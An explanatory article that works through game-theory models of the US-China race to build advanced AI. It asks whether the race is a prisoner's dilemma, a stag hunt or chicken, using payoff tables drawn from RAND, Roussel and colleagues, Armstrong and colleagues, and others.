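# The prisoner's dilemma in international AI development, and whether one defecting state could dominate a coalition

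## What is the prisoner's dilemma argument about the AI race?

The prisoner's dilemma is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players each do what is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Scholars of international politics have long applied the model to arms races. In the 2020s it became a standard reason for doubting that states could agree to slow the development of advanced AI. According to this argument, each state does better by continuing development whatever its rivals do, so an agreement would collapse, and one state that broke it could dominate the rest.

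The United States and China are the two states that matter most. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes one AI race among a handful of companies and a second between two superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement to restrain it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the leading American developers. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the race with only two players because the necessary computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated.

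Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at nearly all of it. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, nobody can stop it, and the harm reaches every state. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI. Racing means developing AI at full speed, while restraint means holding back for safety, alone or under an agreement. A state defects if it races while others hold back, whether it breaks an agreement or never joins one.

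### Two prisoners and four payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two people, Tanya and Cinque, who have been arrested for robbing a bank and put in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges.

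If Cinque stays silent, Tanya walks free if she confesses and serves a token sentence if she doesn't. If he confesses, she gets early parole if she confesses too and a long sentence if she doesn't. She should therefore confess in both cases, and so should Cinque, since he faces the same offer. But when both confess, they each spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. For two states developing AI, T (the temptation) is the payoff for racing alone, R (the reward) is the payoff for mutual restraint, P (the punishment) is the payoff for mutual racing, and S (the sucker's payoff) is the payoff for holding back while the other state races. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In the table, 4 is the best outcome and 1 is the worst, and State A's payoff is listed first.

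| Prisoner's dilemma | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 (R, R) | 1, 4 (S, T) |
| **State A races** | 4, 1 (T, S) | 2, 2 (P, P) |

If State B holds back, State A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If State B races, State A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore State A's dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever State B does. The same is true for State B, so both states race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

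Each state needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way. It doesn't have to predict what the other will do or know what the other wants. Even a state that fully trusted its rival to hold back would still race, because its payoff would be 4 instead of 3.

Mutual racing is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues explain the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second, because a friend who switched shops would drink alone. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be a poor outcome, as mutual racing is here. When a game has several equilibria, the theory does not determine which one the players will reach.

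### The stag hunt

The stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, is the main alternative to the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, which he is sure to catch but likes less than stag, the others get nothing. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) applied the hunters' preferences to states. In his version, states most prefer general disarmament, then being armed while others are disarmed, then an arms competition, and least prefer being disarmed while others are armed.

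| Stag hunt | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 4, 4 (R, R) | 1, 3 (S, T) |
| **State A races** | 3, 1 (T, S) | 2, 2 (P, P) |

Swapping R and T is enough to make racing no longer dominant. A state does best to hold back if the other holds back (4 against 3) and to race if the other races (2 against 1). There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both states prefer the first. The obstacle to restraint is each state's doubt about the other, which is why Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest for superintelligence a "trust dilemma".

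How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Suppose the numbers in the tables measure what each outcome is worth, and let *p* be State A's estimate of the probability that State B will hold back. In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to State A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If holding back alone is far worse, with S at −10 instead of 1, State A should hold back only when *p* is above 12/13, or about 92%. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* is high enough, because racing is always worth 1 more than restraint.

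Jervis made the same point with the example of a hungry hunter. A man who will starve unless he eats today is likely to go after the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Shlomit Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint on AI is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

Analysts disagree about which game describes the AI race. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses the prisoner's dilemma, and Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a single round of that game between the United States and China. By contrast, Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), compare the competition to a stag hunt, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation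 on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

### From RAND to the arms race

The prisoner's dilemma had a military setting from the start. After the Second World War, the RAND Corporation recruited mathematicians, including Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, to study strategy scientifically. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play a game with these payoffs one hundred times in a row to see whether people would settle into the equilibrium. The players did not, and the mathematician John Nash commented that a long series of linked rounds is a different game from a single round. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name first appeared in print in a 1957 work by Luce and Raiffa.

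The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the dilemma with nuclear weapons. Building them reduces a state's payoff by 1, and a state that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. A state therefore gains a net 1 if it races alone (T), gets 0 if neither races (R), loses 1 if both race and reach a standoff (P), and loses 2 if only its rival races (S). The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

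Two people in the same country could escape such a trap by signing a contract, because a court would punish whoever broke it. Jervis begins from the fact that no institution can make and enforce laws between states, so a policy that rewards everyone if all cooperate may be disastrous for a state whose partners do not. Each state might gladly give up the power to defect if the others did too, but nobody can take that power from them. A government also cannot bind its successors, so a partner that is sincere today may change its mind under new leaders.

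Jervis adds the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began to build a fleet before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be a weapon aimed at them, and overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the British navy. In this way, two states that want only safety can frighten each other into an arms race.

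Jervis also found a case in which officials had ranked the payoffs themselves. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain gained an advantage. If Russia built and Britain did not, Britain was much worse off. If both built, the two lines cancelled out and the money was wasted. The army recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis observed that this omission strongly biased the analysis. In the notation of the tables, the army had estimated T, S and P but left out R, which is needed to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt.

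*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states without a common authority. It also argues that a security dilemma need not have the effects that others ascribe to it.

### Three claims in one argument

The argument, as applied to AI, is now part of ordinary politics. In July 2026, as employees of the leading laboratories petitioned for a way to slow development, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. On 13 September, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that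 he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). His answer, like the railway memorandum, compares winning with losing and omits the case in which both sides hold back.

People who use the argument against an international agreement usually have three separate claims in mind:

1. Each state gains by racing, whatever the others do.
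2. An agreement to hold back therefore needs every state.
3. A single defector's lead would compound until that state dominated the rest.

The claims are often made together. In a 2026 defence of racing, Hunter Ash wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," and added that a treaty would be close to impossible to enforce. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out to rebut his defence. Only the claim that each state gains by racing is part of the prisoner's dilemma itself. That claim concerns only the order of the payoffs, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out when it sets out the payoffs behind the case for racing, which it then rejects.

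An agreement to hold back can benefit its members even in a prisoner's dilemma where most states keep racing. Suppose there are ten states, and each gains 2 by racing but lowers every other state's payoff by 1. Each state does better by racing whatever the others do, but if all ten race, each ends up with 2 − 9 = −7. If four agree to hold back while the other six race, the four get −6 each. They are better off than if all ten had raced, although each could still gain by breaking the agreement.

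The agreement would not be safe even if every state joined. If all ten states held back, each would have a payoff of 0, and any one of them could still raise its payoff to 2 by defecting. Changing the payoffs could keep members in, either through penalties for leaving or through terms that leave a defector little to gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accordingly compares possible AI agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race.

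Universal membership is necessary only if a single outsider would leave all the other states worse off than an open race would. A state with advanced chips, large data centres and skilled researchers might be able to do this, but it is hard to believe that most states could if compute and talent are as concentrated as Roussel and colleagues say. Some proposals for governing AI don't require every state to join. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards for telling military AI from civilian AI.

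The claim that a defector's lead would grow goes further beyond what the game shows. Racing is dominant in the first table even if T is only slightly greater than R, and a single-round game can't show a lead growing over time. Even if racing is the dominant choice, it doesn't follow that a state that races will dominate the others. A defender of the argument also has to show that existing AI speeds up the building of better AI, that rivals cannot catch up by copying, and that the leader can turn its lead into power over other states before they respond. Fear of that outcome is common. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* describes a belief among American laboratories and the Trump administration that losing the race would hand Beijing control of the world order.

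American officials had an earlier version of this dispute when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Supporters warned that if the Soviet Union got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Opponents, as Jervis recounts, thought the American margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. Both sides could have agreed that falling behind was the worst outcome, but they disagreed about how bad it was and whether the country could recover from it. James Fearon, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, takes the calmer view of AGI. He argues that it will not give any state a reliable way to disarm a nuclear rival in a first strike, so even a state with a massive economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade that rival.

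Careful defenders of racing add premises to the argument. *Why I Think Pause Is Impossible*, a 2026 essay, says a pause could work only if the game continued indefinitely, states could verify compliance, pausing were rational, and uncertainty favoured caution. It denies all four conditions. Three of them concern time, information and risk, which the first table leaves out.

The danger of domination can be real even when racing is not the dominant strategy. Suppose a state racing alone would probably lose control of what it built. T would then fall below R, and neither state would want to race against a rival that was holding back. But if each still believed that being left behind would be ruinous, S would stay very low, and each would need to be about 92% confident that its rival would hold back, as in the earlier example, before holding back itself. Two such states might well race, and from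 outside they would look just like two states in a prisoner's dilemma. But good evidence that the other side was holding back would be enough to stop them, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each state would still gain by racing.

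## Under what payoffs is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Ranking the four outcomes from 4 down to 1 doesn't explain why a state would prefer one to another. Several researchers have derived the payoffs from estimates of how much the first state to build AGI would gain, how much racing improves a state's chance of being first, and how much harm a rushed system would do. Depending on those estimates, the race can be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, or a game in which both states hold back without needing to trust each other.

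The simplest way to get a prisoner's dilemma is to leave the danger of a misaligned system out of the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Suppose that racing produces a capability of 1, holding back produces 0, and the coefficient is 2. A state then gets 1 if it races alone (T), 0 if both hold back (R), −1 if both race (P) and −2 if only its rival races (S). Racing adds 1 to a state's security whatever the rival does, so it is dominant by construction. The calculation omits misalignment on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate threat and misalignment a later one. A model can test whether the danger of misalignment could change a state's choice only if it includes the harm in that state's payoff.

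### The RAND model

RAND's model, which Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon built in 2025, does count it. Two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from risk mitigation. A state that shows restraint by keeping to the baseline pace is still building AGI, only more carefully. One of the two states is certain to develop AGI first.

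The first state to build AGI receives *A*. The other receives *B*, its gain from using the technology once it spreads. The difference, *A* − *B*, is the first-mover advantage. If both states race or both hold back, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the state that holds back has a chance *x* of being first, between 0 and 50%. If either state races, both suffer a harm *c* from loss of control, the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers.

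Each payoff is an average of A and B, weighted by the chance of winning, minus *c* if anyone has raced:

- T = (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c*
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − *c*
- S = *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c*

If its rival holds back, a state gains T − R by racing, which equals (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*. The product (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the first-mover advantage. If its rival races, the state gains P − S by racing too, which equals (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) and is positive as long as being first is worth more than being second. Both states always prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, because R − P equals *c*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) is greater than *c*, and a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game, if it is less.

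Take A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.3. Racing raises a state's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70% against a restrained rival or from 30% to 50% against a racing one. The first-mover advantage is 8, so those 20 points are worth 1.6. If *c* is 1, then T is 6.6, R is 6, P is 5 and S is 3.4, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, then T is 4.6, R is still 6, P is 3 and S is 1.4, and the game is a stag hunt.

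Like a larger catastrophe, a smaller benefit from racing can change the game. If *c* is still 1 but cutting corners barely speeds up the work, so that *x* is 0.45, racing adds only 5 percentage points to a state's chance of winning. That gain is worth 0.4, and the race is a stag hunt. A smaller gap between first and second prize has the same effect. Analysts disagree about the size of all these quantities, and RAND offers the model as a neutral way to compare their positions.

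### How much trust a stag hunt requires

Let *p* again be a state's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)S and racing is worth *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. The difference between them is *p*(R − T) − (1 − *p*)(P − S): what a state gains by trusting a rival that deserves it, less what it loses by trusting one that does not. Setting the difference to zero gives the lowest confidence at which holding back makes sense:

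*p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With *c* = 3, a state gains 1.6 by racing if its rival races (P − S) and 1.4 by holding back if its rival holds back (R − T), so it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 53% likely to do the same.

In RAND's model, the two differences in the denominator always add up to *c*, so the required confidence in this example is 1.6 divided by *c*. It is 94% when *c* is 1.7, 50% when *c* is 3.2, and 10% when *c* is 16. A shared danger barely large enough to end the prisoner's dilemma would do little to end the race, because each state would need to be almost certain that the other would cooperate.

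The 50% mark matters because a state that knows nothing about its rival may as well treat the rival's choice as a coin toss. At *c* = 3 such a state would race, although mutual restraint would give it twice as much as mutual racing. Game theorists call mutual racing the risk-dominant equilibrium in a case like this. Once *c* passes 3.2, the same state would choose restraint, and would race only if it had a specific reason to distrust its rival.

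### When one racer brings the whole danger

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in RAND's model however large the shared cost *c* becomes. If *c* is 100, mutual restraint is still worth 6, mutual racing is worth −94, and holding back alone is worth −95.6. A state would hold back if it thought there was even a 2% chance that its rival would too. But a state that was certain its rival was racing would also race, because racing would leave it 1.6 better off than holding back alone.

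This follows from the assumption that a single racer is enough to impose all of *c* on everyone. Once its rival is racing, a state that holds back does not reduce the danger and lowers its own chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The assumption is somewhat plausible if *c* stands for great-power conflict, since one state's racing may be enough to cause a crisis. It is less convincing for loss of control, where a second reckless project would presumably make an accident more likely.

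RAND lists the assumption among the model's limitations. Without it, a state gains by racing whenever the 1.6 it expects to win exceeds the shared cost that its own racing adds. The table keeps A, B and *x* the same and varies how much of the cost comes from the second racer.

| Cost if one races | Cost if both race | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
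| 3 | 3 | 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 1.4 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 4 | 6.6 | 6 | 2 | 3.4 | Chicken |
| 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 6 | 0 | 1.4 | Both hold back |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In this game, each state wants to race if its rival holds back and to hold back if its rival races, because a double race is the worst outcome for both. RAND dismisses chicken as unrealistic because, with a fixed shared cost, it could arise only if a rushed AGI benefited the world. But chicken arises with ordinary numbers if most of the danger comes from the second racer. In the last row, each state's racing adds 3 to the cost, which is more than the 1.6 it stands to win, so neither state races, whatever it expects the other to do.

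By contrast, Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the race. In the simplest version of his model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I. If the system is safe, that state wins a prize V and the other gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both states lose D. Each state bears the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it deploys first or second, so D cancels out when a state compares the two positions.

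Suppose the chance of safety is one half and I is 1. Being first is then better than being second whenever the prize, V, is above 2. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 12 if the damage from a catastrophe, D, is 10, and only when V is above 102 if D is 100. When V is between 2 and the higher threshold, states deploy even though they expect to lose. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as D increases.

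The algebra is right, but it compares only being first with being second. It leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys, which is worth 0 to both and which both would prefer anywhere in the suicide region. Tan thus compares P with S and leaves out R, much as the British army did when it considered the railway to Seistan. He defends the omission by saying that RAND's model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes the other is accelerating. His result explains well why such a race is hard to stop from within, but it doesn't show that the states had to start it.

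### A model in which a careful winner is safe

In RAND's model, a state that holds back against a racing rival faces the full danger even if it wins. If the danger instead depends on how the winning system was built, a careful state prevents the catastrophe by beating a reckless one. In the example with *x* = 0.3, a single racer then causes only 70% of *c* on average, because its careful rival wins 30% of the time. A second racer adds the other 30%. Racing stops being the best response to a rival that holds back when *c* passes about 2.3. When *c* passes about 5.3, a state would do better to hold back even if it knew that its rival was racing.

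Roussel and colleagues build their model of superintelligence on this principle. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the technology, based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be well above 1 because the harm from ruin may far exceed the benefit of victory. As in RAND's model, a state that pauses can still build the technology later, and if both states pause, one of them still wins safely.

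A state's chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the two and on σ, which stands for technological uncertainty. When the states are equal, a racing state beats a paused one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/σ)). With σ at 0.1 this is 81.8%, which leaves 18.2% for the paused state. The payoffs at W = 1 are:

- T = 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C)
- R = 0.5
- P = 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C
- S = 0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15C

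T equals R when C is about 1.6, and P equals S when C is about 8.9. These thresholds divide the values of C into three ranges, and the table shows one example from each.

| Cost of loss of control (C) | T | R | P | S | Result for equal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

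If C is the harm from losing control divided by the value of a safe win, both states race when C is below about 1.6, a case Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, which they call Trust, and each state pauses only if it is confident enough that the other will too. The confidence required falls from 79% at C = 2 to 31% at C = 4 and 3% at C = 8. Above 8.9, which they call Safe Harmony, both states pause whatever they expect of each other.

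The upper threshold is so high because pausing alone achieves little when the states are evenly matched. It cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3% and the pausing state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%. The effect of a lone pause depends heavily on the model. In the simulations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a 12-month pause by the leading country alone reduces the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, close to the 27% from a mutual pause. But in those simulations the leader has a year's head start and can use it to pause, and the danger ends as soon as the first country finishes the race.

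Both thresholds fall when winning matters less. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, equal states race whatever the other does only while C is below 0.8, and pause whatever the other does once C is above 5.9. Greater uncertainty also lowers the thresholds. With σ at 0.2, luck matters more and a racing state beats a paused one only 68% of the time, so the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues consider a single decision, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three ranges in a model where two firms can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. At low risk the firms race, at intermediate risk both racing and a safe shared pace are equilibria, and at high risk perpetual racing is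 no longer an equilibrium.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, a firm with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe for good. But if the rival will race whatever happens, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, while racing at once earns 0.3448. The leader therefore races, though it gains only about 1.5% by doing so. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

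### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

A symmetric table cannot show cases where racing is the dominant choice for only one state. Suppose C is 1 and the leader is 0.1 ahead on the scale that Roussel and colleagues use, which gives it a 73% chance of winning if both states behave alike. The leader would now rather pause if the laggard paused. The laggard gains by racing whatever the leader does, and if the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 62%. The leader can foresee this, so it races as well. Both states race, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but an agreement would need to change only the laggard's incentives.

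With a wider lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both race or both pause. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still wins 62% of the time, because its lead is greater than the 0.15 that racing adds. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader now does best to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion.

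At C = 2, for example, the leader expects 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing if the laggard races. If the leader pauses, the laggard expects 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing. The risk of catastrophe is then 5.7%, compared with 15% if both race, and it arises only if the laggard wins. So in this model, a state that starts far enough behind can defect without causing the leader to race too. Defecting triples the laggard's chance of coming first to 38%, but the leader is still more likely to win.

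One experiment offers some evidence that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which advanced them 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

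The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and less likely when they were ahead. The effect of being ahead is barely significant when the analysis accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). The experiment also did not test how people respond to a shared danger, because only the player who chose unsafe development bore the risk.

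### Where these models began

The idea that competitors trade safety for speed goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, for instance, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

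Armstrong and colleagues vary how much the teams mind losing to one another. They call this enmity. At enmity 0 a team does not care who builds a safe AI, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. They also vary how much the teams know. Applying their formulas to a case in which capabilities range from 0 to 2 gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
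|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity plays the same role here as the first-mover advantage does in the later models, and reducing it always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. More information can raise or lower the risk. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities see little benefit in cutting corners on safety, because the gap between them is likely to be larger than anything they could gain that way. When everyone's capability is public, a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. A leader with a comfortable margin can be careful, but close races are common enough that public information is the most dangerous condition in this case. At lower enmity, and when capability counts for little, public information can be safer than private.

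More teams generally mean more risk. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also models how the number of competing AI companies affects their pace. Each company decides how much of its compute to use to make its AI more capable. It weighs the chance of leading the market against the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every company, but counts only its own share of that loss. Adding companies gives each one a stronger incentive to hurry, provided that having more companies doesn't itself raise the risk at a given pace.

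Gan assumes, following a published scenario, that three racing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a rule that bound all three and maximised their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4%. He calculates that removing the prize for coming first, while each company still ignores the harm to the others, would close more than 90% of the gap between the two risks, or 69% if the starting risk is 25%. These shares depend on whether the prize is removed before or after the companies start to count that harm, and averaging over both orders lowers them to 65% and 44%. The result still suggests that much of the pressure to race comes from the first-mover advantage, and the rest from a state's or company's indifference to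 its rivals' losses.

If a single racer brought on the whole danger, as RAND assumes, one company's restraint could do no good by itself. In Gan's model, it does some good. When one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down part of the way, and the industry's risk falls, though by much less than the full reduction.

### What the models take for granted

RAND treats each state as a single decision-maker and assumes that governments set the pace and their companies follow. Roussel and colleagues also treat states as single decision-makers, but acknowledge that an American administration has to win elections every four years, which may favour choices that a state with long-term interests would reject. In Gan's model, the rivals are companies, which could be in the same country. If they are, their government could remove the rivalry by imposing a common pace, without a foreign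 agreement. A model that treats each state as a single decision-maker cannot represent this step.

These two models also allow only two choices, although a government could keep developing AI while moving more compute into safety research. Roussel and colleagues expect this middle course to be best under some narrow set of conditions. But the race probably doesn't depend on the limit of two choices. Armstrong and colleagues let teams pick any level of safety, Fudenberg and Koh let firms pick any speed, and both still find cases in which everyone rushes.

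The assumption of a single winner may matter more. In RAND's model, AGI is certain to arrive and exactly one state builds it. Roussel and colleagues say σ covers doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%. Their race also stops at the first success, so the losing state never goes on to build a dangerous system. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% probability of catastrophe if the danger ends when the first country finishes the race, and 79% if the second country goes on to finish too.

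Finally, both models assume that the states agree about the danger. In RAND's example, suppose State A puts the shared cost at 3 and State B puts it at 1. State B is then in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever State A does. State A is in a stag hunt and would hold back if it could rely on State B to do the same, but if it knows what State B believes, it expects State B to race and races too. With two players, one unworried government is enough to start a race. Persuading State A that the danger is even greater would not change this, because its best response to a racing rival does not depend on *c*.

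States may also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to be first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe, D. If a state put the probabilities at 60% and 40%, the premium would be 2 for a D of 10 and 20 for a D of 100. When both states think this way, expecting a worse catastrophe makes each hurry more, whereas in the models where they share the same beliefs it makes them hurry less.

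## Do the real stakes fit those payoffs?

Racing is dominant only if T is above R and P is above S. Few critics dispute the second condition, that a state would rather race than fall behind. Most argue that T is lower, or R higher, than supporters of racing believe.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction about superintelligence: "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." He also thought a state a few months behind might never catch up. If he is right, T is very high and S is very low.

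Aschenbrenner argued that a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand how much it could gain by winning. Each side would know that the other had a strong reason to break a treaty, so they could not rely on a treaty even if both feared AI.

Hunter Ash adds that AI lacks the threat of retaliation that has kept states from using nuclear weapons. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them and still retaliate if an enemy attacks. But he says safety advocates themselves treat building AGI and using it as the same act, so a state that hasn't built it has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that not building AGI makes sense only if a state puts the chance of catastrophe well above 50%.

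Supporters of racing can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still doubt that racing makes one much more likely. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument for this view in *Against racing to AGI*, though they reject racing themselves. Safety researchers need advanced AI systems, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing development would also slow progress on safety. If so, *c*, the harm that racing adds in RAND's model, is small.

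Supporters may also regard a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a catastrophe. In RAND's example, where coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, racing alone is worthwhile only if it adds less than 1.6 to the shared loss. If coming second is worth −40, racing alone is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 10.

The case still has defenders. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that the United States and China are investing so heavily because AI could greatly amplify a state's power. Some critics accept part of the case. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asserts more than he demonstrates when he calls a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world. But Bauschard agrees with him that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

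According to the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), the two states can at least make the race safer. That would help both, but also weaken their reason to stop. If safety measures cut the shared harm in RAND's example from 3 to 1, each state's payoff from mutual racing rises from 3 to 5, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why winning could be dangerous

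Katzke and Futerman grant the two main premises of the case for racing: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments know this. They argue that if these premises are true, the race is dangerous for the winner in three ways.

War is the first danger. A nuclear-armed state that expects a rival's AI project to make its deterrent useless has a reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons to keep the war limited. Root's single-round game also ends in mutual sabotage, although cooperation would give both countries the highest economic growth. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to escape this danger. Its rivals may not understand what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing to build it. The leader may keep the project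 secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or its rivals may think they can still win, but then the race is close and leaves no time for safety.

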